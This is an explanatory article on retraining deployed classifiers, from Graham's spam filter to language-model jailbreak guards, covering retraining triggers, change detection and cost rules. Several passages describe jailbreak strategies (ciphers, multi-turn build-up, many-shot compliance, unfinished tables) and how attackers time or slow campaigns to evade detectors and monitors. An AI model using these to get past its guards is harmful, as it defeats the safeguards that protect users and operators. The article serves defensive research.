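# Retraining deployed classifiers on the attacks they meet: triggers, update rules and oscillation

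## How a classifier is retrained on the attacks it meets

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter separates spam from legitimate email, a malware detector separates harmful files from harmless ones, and a jailbreak detector picks out prompts written to make a language model break its rules. Engineers build most of these with machine learning. They collect examples, label each one correctly, and run an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. This method assumes that later inputs will resemble the examples, but spammers have an incentive to send email that doesn't.

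*Closed-loop retraining* means retraining a deployed classifier on inputs collected in use, when the classifier influences what those inputs are. Attackers look for inputs the current version misses, the operator trains the next version on those inputs, and the attackers look again. Operators have retrained spam filters this way since the early 2000s, and by 2026 at least one company was doing the same with the small models that screen traffic to chatbots.

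### One turn of the loop

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter simple enough to follow by hand. It works from two piles of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, and gives every word a spam probability

p = s / (s + 2h)

where s is the number of times the word occurs in the spam pile divided by the number of spam messages, and h is the same figure for the legitimate pile. (The 2 is there to protect legitimate mail.) Graham kept p between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave 0.4 to any word the filter had never met. To judge a message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose p lies furthest from 0.5, multiplies their p's together to get A, multiplies the values of 1 − p together to get B, and flags the message if A / (A + B) exceeds 0.9.

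If "cheap" has occurred 200 times in the 4,000 spams and 20 times in the 4,000 legitimate messages, then s is 0.05, h is 0.005 and p is 0.83. A fifteen-word spam that would score 0.70 on its other fourteen words scores 0.92 with "cheap" included, so the filter blocks it.

The spammer tries "che4p", an example misspelling from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014). The word is new to the filter, so it gets a score of 0.4. The message's score drops to 0.61, and the message reaches the inbox.

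Some recipients report the spam that gets past the filter. Graham wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that people would label their mail as they deleted it. Plenty of them won't bother, so the operator sees only part of what got through. The reported copies go into a *buffer*, which holds suspicious inputs until retraining. The *trigger* is the rule that decides when retraining starts. It might be a count of reports, though in Graham's design retraining on fewer than five would not change how the filter treats "che4p", because it ignores words that rare.

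With five reports in the spam pile and no legitimate uses, p for "che4p" rises to the cap of 0.99, and the same message now scores 0.996. The misspelling is now worse for the spammer than the word it replaced, because legitimate senders sometimes write "cheap" but almost never write "che4p". Graham expected this, and it was the main reason for his optimism about such filters. The operator tests the new version on mail kept out of training and then deploys it, which ends the *round* (one attack phase followed by one update).

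The spammer then tries "ch3ap", which was not in the filter's training data. A year after the first essay, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spam written specifically to beat these filters had begun to appear. He said spammers could do this only by adding innocent-looking words or using fewer words typical of spam, and they were trying both. His own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

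The test before deployment has to measure two error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of attacks that it misses. Before Graham turned to statistics, he found that a one-line rule flagging any email with the word "click" would catch 79.7% of his spam at a false positive rate of 1.2%, so its false negative rate was 20.3%. He thought that for most users, losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. An update that caught "che4p" by flagging every word with a digit in it would lower the false negative rate, but it would also flag legitimate emails that contain part numbers.

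The third quantity is *response time*, which runs from the first successful use of an attack to the deployment of a classifier that stops it. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, splits the cycle into four phases. In the first, nobody has noticed the attack. In the second, the defender has noticed it and is building a response. In the third, the defence works and the attacker hasn't yet realised. In the fourth, the attacker is reworking the attack. Response time covers the first two phases, which the defender wants to shorten, while making the other two longer. Facebook lengthened the third by hiding suspected phishers' messages from everyone except the senders. It lengthened the fourth by relying on features that cost money to change, such as network addresses, rather than on wording. Attacks can still do harm in the first phase. In one phishing campaign that Stein and colleagues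 plot, the system didn't detect the attack until the eighth hour, and by then the attackers had been using stolen accounts to steal more.

Jailbreak detectors now go through the same steps. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor runs around its own detector. When staff confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful topic has slipped past, language models write about 4,000 training examples modelled on it, another program checks and thins them, and the company trains a new version. That version goes live only if its F1 score, which both misses and false alarms lower, reaches 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with the 40 to 90 that the company's staff used to need. These times start when staff begin to confirm a threat,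 so they leave out however long the attack ran before anyone spotted it. Between April and June 2026 the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data.

### Why one mistake is enough

Even a filter that is already 98% accurate may be worth retraining, because 98% accuracy offers little protection against an attacker. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) explains that accuracy is measured on test inputs drawn independently of one another, but an attacker need not choose inputs that way and can resend a message that gets through.

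If a fixed classifier errs on a share r of inputs, the attacker needs on average 1/r tries to find a mistake. With m tries in all, the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow takes r = 0.02 and m = 10,000. The attacker spends about 50 tries finding an input the classifier gets wrong, then repeats it for the remaining 9,950. The fiftieth try and all the repeats succeed, so the classifier gets 99.51% of the inputs wrong. Better training would have to reduce r to roughly 1 in 10,000 to hold the overall error rate to 5% over those 10,000 tries, and a longer deployment would wipe out even that gain. Making a fixed classifier answer partly at random also helps little, because the attacker can track how often each input works and repeat the most successful one.

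The argument assumes an attacker who can probe the classifier repeatedly with little effort or risk. Goodfellow contrasts someone uploading fake images from anonymous accounts, who can keep trying after each failure, with someone testing patterned glasses in front of a guarded door, who may get arrested on the first attempt. Spam resembles the first case, because a spammer can open a few mailboxes and see which messages arrive.

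Goodfellow concludes that the classifier has to keep changing after deployment. His article is a research agenda and reports no experiments, but his arithmetic can be extended to the filter. Suppose a retrained version arrives each time the spammer has repeated a successful message, such as "che4p", 100 times, and the spammer then needs another 50 tries to find one that works. Then 101 of every 150 messages get through, or 67%. If the new version arrives after 10 repeats, 11 of every 60 get through, or 18%. The filter's accuracy on ordinary test mail is 98% in both cases.

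### Reactive and proactive arms races

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) describe a *reactive* arms race between attacker and designer. The attacker studies the classifier and devises a way to evade it. The designer then studies the new attack samples and, if necessary, updates the classifier by retraining it on them or by adding features (the measured properties the classifier uses) that reveal the attack.

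Sometimes only new features help. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* how spammers in 2005 began putting their text inside images, where word-based filters could not read it. Designers responded with text-recognition software and signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and designers moved on to classifiers that used visual features. Image spam later declined, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues leave open whether the filters were the cause, since images also take more resources to make and send. Designers have also changed how classifiers represent text to deal with misspellings. Google (2023) described spammers using look-alike letters, invisible characters and stuffed keywords against Gmail, and responded with RETVec, a new way of converting text into the numbers that a classifier works on.

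In a *proactive* arms race, before releasing the classifier, the designer repeatedly models the attacker, simulates attacks, measures the damage and builds countermeasures. For the spam filter, that would mean generating "che4p", "ch3ap" and similar misspellings in advance and training on them. Biggio, Fumera and Roli favour this approach because it forces the attacker to spend more time and skill on each step, so the classifier lasts longer between repairs. However, it covers only the attacks the designer thinks of. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) say that proactive work lengthens the time an attacker needs to break the classifier, while reactive work shortens the time the defender needs to notice the break and fix it.

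Sangfor's figures give some idea of how vulnerable a detector remains to new attacks if it is updated only after meeting them. Its detector initially scored 57.95 on prompts that disguise a harmful request in mathematical symbols. Five updates aimed at other threats raised the score to 68.67, and a sixth, which trained the detector on such prompts, raised it to 97.

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) argue against the tendency among security practitioners to treat reactive defence as inferior. In their model, a defender spreads a fixed budget over the routes into a system, the attacker sees the allocation and picks a route, and the defender learns of a route only once someone has used it. A defender who gradually shifts budget towards the attacked routes does almost as well, over enough rounds, as the best fixed defence planned with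 full knowledge of the system. The proof requires that no single attack be ruinous, that moving the budget cost nothing, and that the defender learn from all past attacks rather than overreact to the latest one. It is doubtful that a classifier meets the last condition, since training on new attacks can make it worse at detecting old ones.

In practice, operators mix attacks they generate themselves with attacks they meet in deployment. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes defending a browser agent, a model that acts on web pages for its user, against text hidden in a page or an email that could hijack it. The company trained an automated attacker to find such texts, trained the agent to resist them, and shipped the new version to all users. It also says it can feed attacks seen in the wild into the same process. OpenAI retrains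 the agent itself rather than a separate classifier, but the cycle is the same.

### What the loop is not

In closed-loop retraining, the attacker chooses the examples, and the operator has to work out afterwards which ones were attacks. Adversarial training before release also trains a model on inputs that fooled it, but the developer makes those inputs, chooses when to do so, and can label them correctly because they started from examples with known labels.

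*Concept drift* is change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to their correct labels, and much of it has nothing to do with attackers. For example, legitimate shops write "cheap" far more often in late November. A filter retrained on November mail will handle this, and the shops won't change their wording in response. Sethi and colleagues observe that standard drift methods treat every loss of accuracy alike, even though the changes attackers make depend on which classifier is deployed. Experiments can also blur this distinction. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a jailbreak detector on ten attack types one after another and reported an average defence success rate of 98%. This is useful evidence about learning in sequence, but the attacks came from a fixed dataset, so none was designed in response to an update.

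Online learning updates the classifier after every input, or every labelled one. It needs no buffer or trigger, and it usually leaves no time to test a new version before deploying it. Graham's filter comes close to this if each press of a delete button immediately changes the word counts. Fast updates are useful, but they let anyone who can supply inputs influence the classifier directly, which makes poisoning (planting inputs so that retraining makes the classifier worse) easier.

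### What the operator decides

The trigger settles when to retrain. The operator must still choose an *update policy*, which specifies the data to train on and the models to change. For the spam filter, the data could be only the new "che4p" reports, or those plus the old piles, or perhaps some invented variants as well. If several filters vote on each message, the operator can retrain all of them, retrain only the one that did worst on "che4p", or leave them unchanged and adjust how much each vote counts.

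Bad choices make the retraining loop either too slow or unstable. If it is too slow, the spammer has sent the whole campaign and moved on to "ch3ap" by the time the filter blocks "che4p". Instability can arise when a filter trains only on last week's spam. Once spammers stop using "cheap", the filter will lose its evidence against the word, and they can go back to it. The filter may then alternate indefinitely between blocking "cheap" and blocking its replacement. Retraining sooner and on fewer, fresher examples is the natural way to speed up the loop, but it can easily cause this oscillation.

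## Deciding when to retrain

Operators use four main kinds of trigger. A fixed schedule starts retraining every week or every quarter and needs only a clock. A count starts it once the buffer holds a set number of inputs, which requires somebody to notice attacks. A performance trigger starts it when measured errors rise, which requires correct labels. A cost rule compares the expected damage from waiting with the expected damage from updating, so it also requires estimates of probability and damage. Most production systems use a fixed schedule, as Dasari notes in *When to Retrain* (2026).

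A trigger that fires too readily causes *churn*, the harm done by unnecessary or badly founded updates. For example, a filter retrained on a few mistaken reports may start blocking legitimate mail, and staff will have wasted time testing and deploying it.

### Retraining on a schedule

Suppose a spammer sends *a* messages a day that the filter misses, and the operator needs *L* days to label the data, train a new version and deploy it. If the operator collects training data every *T* days, a campaign starts on average halfway through an interval, so about *a*(*T*/2 + *L*) messages arrive before the fix. Researchers have tried a weekly schedule with jailbreak detectors. For a spam filter on that schedule, with 200 missed messages a day and two days to label, train and deploy, an average of about 1,100 messages get through. A spammer who works out the schedule and starts just after a collection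 closes can send for nine days, or 1,800 messages.

A spammer can do even better by starting just before the collection closes. The training data may then contain only one or two reports of the new misspelling, too few for a filter like Graham's to act on, so the campaign continues until the following week's update.

Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, add that a detector updated at fixed intervals never adapts to malware that appears and vanishes between two updates. Shortening the interval would catch this malware, but would also mean retraining unnecessarily when little was changing.

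### Counting stored inputs

A count trigger starts retraining once the buffer holds N inputs. Let q be the share of attacks that somebody notices and stores. It takes N/q attacks to fill the buffer, and another aL arrive while the operator labels, trains and deploys. The number of attacks that arrive before the fix is therefore

N/q + aL

If 200 attacks arrive each day, one in ten is noticed, and retraining starts after 100 reports, the buffer fills after five days and 1,000 attacks. Another 400 arrive during the two days of work on the new version, for a total of 1,400. Lowering the threshold to 10 reports brings the total down to 500, of which 400 come from the two days of work. Lowering it further to one report would reduce the total by only 90, while cutting the work to one day would reduce it by 200.

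The daily rate a appears only in the second term. A campaign of 20 messages a day also gets 1,000 through before the buffer reaches 100, but takes 50 days. So a count trigger limits how many attacks arrive before retraining starts, not how long the campaign lasts. That is reasonable for spam, where one message does about as much harm as another, but bad for rare attacks that each do serious damage.

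The calculation also assumes that the buffer contains only attacks. Suppose users also report 50 harmless messages a day, such as newsletters they forgot signing up for. The buffer then receives 70 messages a day and reaches 100 in 1.4 days, but only 29% of them are attacks. Collecting 100 attacks still takes five days, by which time the buffer holds 350 messages. When the campaign ends, the harmless reports alone trigger retraining every two days, with no new attacks to learn from. An attacker can also fill the buffer on purpose. Staff can prevent these false triggers by confirming each report before it counts, but some of the labelling delay then comes before the trigger instead of after it.

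*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) uses two thresholds on the number of new files, a low one for a quick fix and a high one for retraining. Its system sorts Windows malware into families, such as the WannaCry ransomware. It turns each file into a point in a 32-dimensional space, arranged so that members of a family lie close together. A file that lies too far from every known family goes into a buffer. Once ten buffered files form a tight cluster, the system treats them as a new family and, without retraining, assigns later files to it if they lie near the cluster's average position. The system retrains only when it has collected 100 files of the new family, using them together with the original data.

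They wait for 100 files because a handful may be unrepresentative, and a network retrained on so few can overfit, learning the quirks of those files rather than what the family has in common. A smaller buffer would allow an earlier response but make changes to the model less stable. They chose 100 by experiment and call it a conservative setting that others can adjust. Some evidence also supports the figure of ten. In a test with eight new families, accuracy rose from 65% with one example of each family to 75% with five and 77% with ten, while using twenty added only one more percentage point.

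On the eight families that Guldemir and colleagues had kept out of training, the F1 score averaged 0.85 with the quick fix and 0.94 after retraining. More than half of that gain came from one family, Vobfus, whose score rose from 0.61 to 0.99. Vobfus often installs malware from families the system already knows, and its files resemble theirs. The system flagged only 98 of 500 Vobfus files as unfamiliar, compared with 499 of 500 for WannaCry. At those rates, about 51 Vobfus files would have to arrive to put ten in the buffer, but only about ten WannaCry files. So q can vary fivefold between attacks, and the operator won't know its value for a new one.

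For the spam campaign, a stopgap like this with a threshold of ten would come after 100 messages instead of 500, if nobody had to check it first. However, the FARM test contained only malware, so harmless files never entered the buffer. The system also labels the 100 files itself, based on which cluster they are near. Another way to avoid waiting for a large buffer is to generate the examples with language models, as Sangfor does.

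### Measuring a drop in performance

A buffer can fill up even when the classifier is working as well as ever. Measuring the error rate avoids this problem, but someone has to label a sample of ordinary traffic, including inputs that nobody reported.

The simplest version uses a fixed threshold. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a web attack detector that uses a store of events labelled by security analysts. Once a day the system measures the detector's accuracy on the whole store, averaged over the classes of event, and retrains it if the result is below 90%. The researchers trained the detector on three types of attack and then introduced three more. F1 fell from 0.905 to 0.465, which they treat as crossing the threshold. After retraining on old and new events together, the detector scored 0.811 on a fresh mixture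 of all six types, compared with 0.596 for the old version.

An average over classes can hide a new attack. The detector has seven classes, so failing completely on one takes 14 points off the average. If a new form of SQL injection (database commands typed into a web form) makes up a tenth of its class, missing every instance takes off only 1.4 points, and a detector at 95% stays well above the threshold. The daily check also runs on the events the detector was trained on, so a new version may do well on the check and badly on live traffic. The check won't reveal this until analysts have labelled some of the new version's mistakes.

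A fixed threshold can react to a single unlucky measurement, yet it ignores a long run of slightly poor ones. The *Page-Hinkley test* adds up the shortfalls instead. Let A(n) be the performance measured at check n, and M(n) the average of all the checks before it. The test keeps a running total

C(n) = min(0, C(n − 1) + A(n) − M(n))

and raises an alarm when C(n) falls below −λ, where λ is a tolerance the operator chooses. Suppose λ is 0.02 and the first two checks both give 0.88, so the total is zero. The third gives 0.87, which is 0.01 below the average so far, and the total becomes −0.01. The fourth gives 0.86, which is 0.017 below the new average, and the total reaches −0.027. That sets off retraining, although no single check was more than 0.02 below the average. The total then goes back to zero and the test starts afresh.

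Molina-Coronado and colleagues applied this test to three Android malware detectors trained on apps from 2012, checking them every quarter from 2013 to 2019. They measured performance as the average of the share of malware caught and the share of harmless apps passed. Retraining every quarter took 28 updates. With the Page-Hinkley test and λ at 0.02, each detector needed only seven or eight, and performance was 2.3% lower on average. Values of λ up to 0.05 made little difference.

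That saves a lot of computation, but somebody still has to label each quarter's apps before the test can run. The experiment assumed that the true labels were available. Each quarter contained just 30 malware samples, and missing two more of them than usual lowers the measure by 0.033, so chance alone could set off the alarm. With one check a quarter, a new kind of malware could spread for three months before the test could detect it.

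### How long detection takes

The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, is closely related to Page-Hinkley, but its detection delay is easier to calculate. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. The test scores each result by comparing how likely it would be after the change with how likely it would be before. Suppose a filter normally gets 1% of messages wrong and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. An error is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln 3, or 1.10, to a running total. A correct result is slightly less likely, at 97% rather than 99%, so each one subtracts 0.02. The total can't drop below zero, so a long run of correct results can't delay detection of a later rise in errors. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

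A higher h means fewer false alarms and slower detection. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average number of inputs between false alarms is at least e to the power h. An operator who accepts one false alarm per 10,000 labelled messages can therefore set h to ln 10,000, which is 9.21. The average delay in detecting a real change is then roughly

ln γ / D

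where γ is the average number of inputs between false alarms and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the results after the change differ from those before it. For an error rate that goes from p to r,

D = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula this way: the alarm needs ln γ units of evidence, and each input after the change supplies D units on average. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) credits the formula to the statistician Gary Lorden and notes that no other test has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM at the same false alarm rate.

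For a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, D is 0.0132 and the delay is about 700 messages. At the new rate, 700 messages contain about 21 errors, which add 23.1 to the total, and 679 correct results, which subtract 13.9. That leaves 9.2, just enough for an alarm. At the old rate, the same 700 messages would contain about seven errors, and the correct results would subtract more than the errors add.

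If the operator accepts only one false alarm per million messages, the delay rises to about 1,050 messages. If staff label 100 messages a day, the first setting detects the change in about a week and gives a false alarm about every 100 days. The second takes three and a half days longer and gives a false alarm about once in 27 years. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the operator can avoid most false alarms with little extra delay.

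These figures are approximate. The 2019 paper on CUSUM gives an upper limit for the delay, about 910 messages for the first setting. Setting h to ln γ is cautious, because the true interval between false alarms is usually longer than the guaranteed minimum. An operator who tunes the threshold by simulation can set it lower and detect the change sooner.

The size of the change matters much more. Suppose the mail system handles 100,000 messages a day, and a campaign of 200 messages a day raises the error rate only from 1% to 1.2%. D then falls to 0.00019, and with the same threshold the test needs nearly 50,000 labelled messages, which would take more than a year at 100 a day. The count trigger with a threshold of 100 would fire in five days, because people report spam that bothers them, whereas a random sample is almost all mail the filter handles correctly. The formula also assumes that the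 size of the change doesn't depend on the test. Ramtin and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the permitted false alarm rate can keep the change so small that detection takes about as long as the interval between false alarms.

### Disagreement as a substitute for labels

If nobody has time to label a sample, the operator can watch how often several classifiers disagree. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, did this for spam blogs, which combine copied text with advertising links. Their *model pool* (a set of classifiers that decide together) had five members, each using a different kind of feature, such as the text, the outgoing links or the HTML tags. They reasoned that a spammer is unlikely to change all of these at once, so a new trick would affect only some of the classifiers.

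In one experiment, a pool of five classifiers was trained on 1,400 blogs from 2005 and run on 1,500 from 2006. After every 100 blogs, both members of a pair were retrained if the rate at which they gave the same answer had fallen below 95% of its original level. This took about 18 individual retrainings and gave an average accuracy of 95.0%, compared with 93% for a pool that was never retrained. Retraining all five classifiers at every check took 65 retrainings and gave 95.1%. Retraining only the classifier involved in the most pairs below the threshold took about seven and gave 94.9%. In a simpler experiment with two classifiers, falling agreement triggered retraining an average of 1.2 times in 14 checks.

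The trigger fails when the classifiers agree on the wrong answer, as Chinavle and colleagues acknowledge. A spammer who copies a whole legitimate blog and changes one link might fool most of the pool, and agreement would remain high or even rise. Conversely, a harmless change in web design could affect the classifier that looks at HTML tags and set off unnecessary retraining. The 2006 blogs also came from a fixed collection that the researchers shuffled, so no spammers were adapting to the retrained pool.

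### Comparing costs

None of these triggers takes account of what an update costs or how much harm the attack is doing. A cost rule does. Let ρ be the probability that the deployed classifier is out of date. Retraining a classifier that is still fine brings an expected cost of (1 − ρ) times the churn cost. Waiting when it is out of date brings an expected cost of ρ times the waiting cost. Waiting is the more expensive choice when

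ρ > churn cost / (churn cost + waiting cost)

This is the rule given by Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, who takes it from standard decision theory.

Suppose a needless update would block 30 legitimate emails. At Graham's rate of ten spams to one lost email, that does as much harm as letting through 300 spams. If 200 spams a day are getting through, waiting one more day lets through another 200, and the operator should retrain once the probability that the update is needed exceeds 300/500, or 60%. If the campaign grows to 2,000 spams a day, the threshold falls to 300/2,300, or 13%, so a larger campaign can justify retraining on weaker evidence.

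The rule is hard to apply at the start of a new attack because the operator does not know how many messages are getting through or how many more the spammer will send. It also compares retraining now only with waiting one more period. Katz notes that planning over the whole sequence could move the boundary between retraining and waiting, since another day of waiting also brings more evidence.

Katz tested a version of the rule that estimates how much accuracy the operator will lose by waiting and retrains if that loss exceeds the cost of an update. The simulation compares the deployed model with a *shadow* copy that keeps learning but makes no live predictions. Katz calls the statistical distance between them learning debt, and it indicates how out of date the deployed model has become. Across 72 simulated settings in which the data changed, the cost rule had a lower total cost than a tuned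 calendar schedule in 67, but beat a tuned CUSUM in only six. A plain threshold on learning debt beat the calendar in all 72 and CUSUM in 58, though its average advantage over CUSUM was only about 2.5%. The cost rule is therefore sound in theory, but poor estimates can make it worse than a simple threshold. All the data was artificial, and it didn't change in response to the model.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) varied the cost of retraining in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. They express it as a ratio α, the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. To offset its cost, an update has to prevent errors equal to a tenth of one period's predictions when α is 0.1, and nine tenths when α is 0.9. On electricity price data, the best possible schedule included between five and six retrainings on average when α was 0.1 and none when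 it was 0.9.

Standard change detectors can't make this distinction. ADWIN, one of the best known, keeps a window of recent data and raises an alarm when one part of the window differs from another by more than chance would explain. The operator can set a significance level, which controls how readily ADWIN raises an alarm, but can't enter a cost. At both levels that Regol and colleagues tried, 5% and 50%, ADWIN retrained about once whatever the value of α. The total cost was lower at the 50% level when the retraining cost was low (2.39 against 2.47), and lower at the 5% level when the retraining cost was high (3.27 against 3.32). These differences are smaller than the variation between trials, but they are in the expected direction, since ADWIN retrains more often at the 50% level. No significance level therefore suits every cost, and Regol and colleagues say that an operator can't know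 in advance which one to use for a given α.

Their own method forecasts the accuracy of present and future models, and retrains if doing so lowers the forecast total cost. It had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets. The forecasts rely on accuracy declining fairly regularly, which is hard to count on when spammers choose when the decline happens.

### Triggers compared with the calendar

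The results of Molina-Coronado and colleagues and of Katz strongly favor triggers over a fixed schedule, but Dasari found the opposite. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations on artificial data, loan records and network traffic containing intrusions, allowing each policy at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One policy spread its retrainings evenly, one retrained when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and one retrained when ADWIN detected a change. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, the even schedule did better than the triggers after both sudden and gradual changes. It was 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate on the artificial data and up to 27 points more accurate on the network data. The triggers were better only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

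The error threshold triggered most of its allowed retrainings on random noise before anything had changed. ADWIN missed gradual changes and left many of its allowed retrainings unused. Dasari also used a credit card fraud dataset in which 190 of the 428 features had shifted without any consistent loss of accuracy. Fraud is so rare in this dataset that the error rate fluctuates, and in 51 of 54 settings ADWIN used all its allowed retrainings on false alarms.

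The results conflict largely because Dasari and Katz treated retraining differently. Dasari gave every policy the same retraining allowance and no credit for leaving any of it unused, which favored schedules because they reliably use it all. Katz penalized every retraining. When the simulated data didn't change, Katz's tuned calendar still retrained about 47 times in 200 periods, while the learning-debt threshold retrained 1.4 times on average. A frequent schedule is hard to beat when updates are easy and safe, but a trigger is worth the extra effort when each update needs careful testing or risks blocking legitimate mail.

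None of these experiments included attackers who responded to the updates. A spammer can exploit a known schedule, as the example of 1,800 messages shows, so the case against retraining on a fixed schedule is stronger than these results suggest. Of Dasari's three patterns, the one in which triggers outperformed a fixed schedule is the closest to a spammer who goes back to writing "cheap" after the filter has stopped treating it as a sign of spam.

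Dasari found that the choice of when to retrain hardly mattered if the model also learned from each labelled input as it arrived. In 54 comparisons, no retraining policy differed from never retraining by a practically important amount. This result depends on having a correct label for every input immediately, which a spam filter does not have.

### Guards against constant retriggering

A sensitive trigger can fire several times for the same attack. Suppose it fires after every 10 reports, and 20 reports come in a day. It first fires after half a day, but the retrained classifier isn't deployed for another two days. In that time, 40 more reports come in and fire the trigger four more times. These reports all concern the old version, and the retraining already under way may well fix the problem they describe.

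The remedy is a minimum interval between retrainings, at least as long as it takes to train and deploy a new version. Dasari's simulator similarly blocks new triggers until the previous retraining has finished, and its ADWIN policy waits for 300 inputs before evaluating a newly started model. With a count trigger, the operator should also run the new version on the stored reports when it goes live and count only the ones it still misses.

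Blocking new retraining while an update is in progress can make the model miss scheduled updates. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was scheduled every 500 inputs, but each update took 520 inputs to train and deploy. Every second retraining was therefore blocked, and the model got only half its planned updates.

Retraining can also trigger repeatedly when it doesn't fully solve the problem. The web attack detector that Alboushy and colleagues tested recovered to an F1 of 0.811, well short of 0.90. If its accuracy on fresh events were similar at the daily check, the system would retrain the next day, and again the day after, on almost the same data.

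Separate on and off thresholds prevent random variation in the error rate from triggering repeated retraining. Suppose a filter starts retraining when its error rate exceeds 3%, and can't start again until the rate has dropped below 1.5%. If an update brings the true rate down to 2.8%, random variation will still push about a third of daily samples of 1,000 messages above 3%. A single threshold would therefore trigger two or three retrainings a week, while the two thresholds allow only the first. However, the trigger may still be off when a new attack arrives, so the operator needs a time limit, after which a person investigates why the error rate hasn't dropped below 1.5%.

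Another guard is to require several bad measurements in a row. If chance puts one measurement in 20 over the threshold, three in a row will exceed it about once in 8,000 tries, provided the measurements are independent. This delays retraining by at least two more measurements. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested such a rule on flight delay data, retraining only after measured drift was too high for three batches in a row. It still updated the model in 11% of batches, slightly more often than a schedule of one batch in ten. The rule filters out brief noise, but it probably fired repeatedly because measured drift stayed high after an update. Under both policies, the models predicted delays little better than chance, so the experiment is better evidence of how often the policies retrained than of how well they worked.

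Every guard also gives attackers some time. If the minimum interval is a week and the spammer switches to "ch3ap" the day after an update, the operator can't start retraining for six days and needs another two to finish. At 200 messages a day, that makes 1,600 messages, compared with 500 for the same count trigger without the guard. An operator can let a surge of confirmed reports override the interval, but a spammer who sends slowly enough will stay below the threshold for that too.

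## What a fast response gains and what it costs

A filter retrained after the first report of "che4p" stops the campaign sooner than one retrained after the tenth, but it has far fewer examples to learn from. The first reported message might also mention Leeds, end in three exclamation marks and offer free delivery. A training algorithm can't tell from that message alone that the misspelling marks the campaign and the other details are incidental.

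Suppose the campaign's messages draw on 1,000 incidental features like these, and each feature independently appears in one message in five. One reported message contains about 200 of them. Two share about 40, three share about 8, and five probably share none, while "che4p" appears in all five. A handful of examples is therefore enough to rule out most incidental features, provided the examples differ. Spammers send many copies of the same message, and extra copies don't rule out any more features.

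The gain from reacting to the first report can be small. In the earlier example, lowering the count trigger from ten reports to one stopped only 90 more messages. Suppose the hastier update also blocks 10 more of the 100,000 legitimate emails that arrive each day. The false positive rate rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody is likely to notice. But at Graham's rate of ten spams to one lost email, those 10 blocked emails do as much harm as 100 spams. By the end of the first day, this harm exceeds the benefit of stopping the 90 messages, and it recurs daily until somebody corrects the filter.

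### Generating the missing examples

A single report lacks variety, so one solution is to generate more varied examples of the attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release, so the researchers suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing a few examples.

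They tested the idea on six attack strategies:

- rewriting a request with a second language model until the target complies
- hiding the request in an unfinished table or program
- asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing
- filling the prompt with examples of a model complying
- leading up to the request over several turns
- writing the request in a cipher

Each strategy also had a variant that the defender never saw. For example, the defender saw a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, while the unseen cipher variant used Morse code. The researchers used 100 harmful requests to produce the training attacks, another 100 for the test on the same strategies, and 100 more for the test on unseen variants.

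The defender started with one successful jailbreak from each strategy. A language model summarised how each one worked, then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues tried five ways of using the results. They fine-tuned the guard (a classifier that reads each prompt before the chatbot does), wrote text-matching rules, trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, showed the guard the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt, and added protective instructions to the end of the user's prompt.

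Fine-tuning worked best. On average across three chatbots, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. The text-matching rules also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants, as one would expect of rules that look for particular strings.

The generated attacks serve the same purpose as the five different spam reports. The harmful request changes from one to the next while the strategy stays the same, so the guard gains little by memorising the request. To test whether this variety mattered, and not just the amount of training, Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size by repeating examples when they generated fewer variants. The fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks across the two test sets when trained with no variants, and about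 1.3% with 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. The strongest model reduced successful attacks by about 40% compared with the weakest, and the improvement from weakest to strongest wasn't steady.

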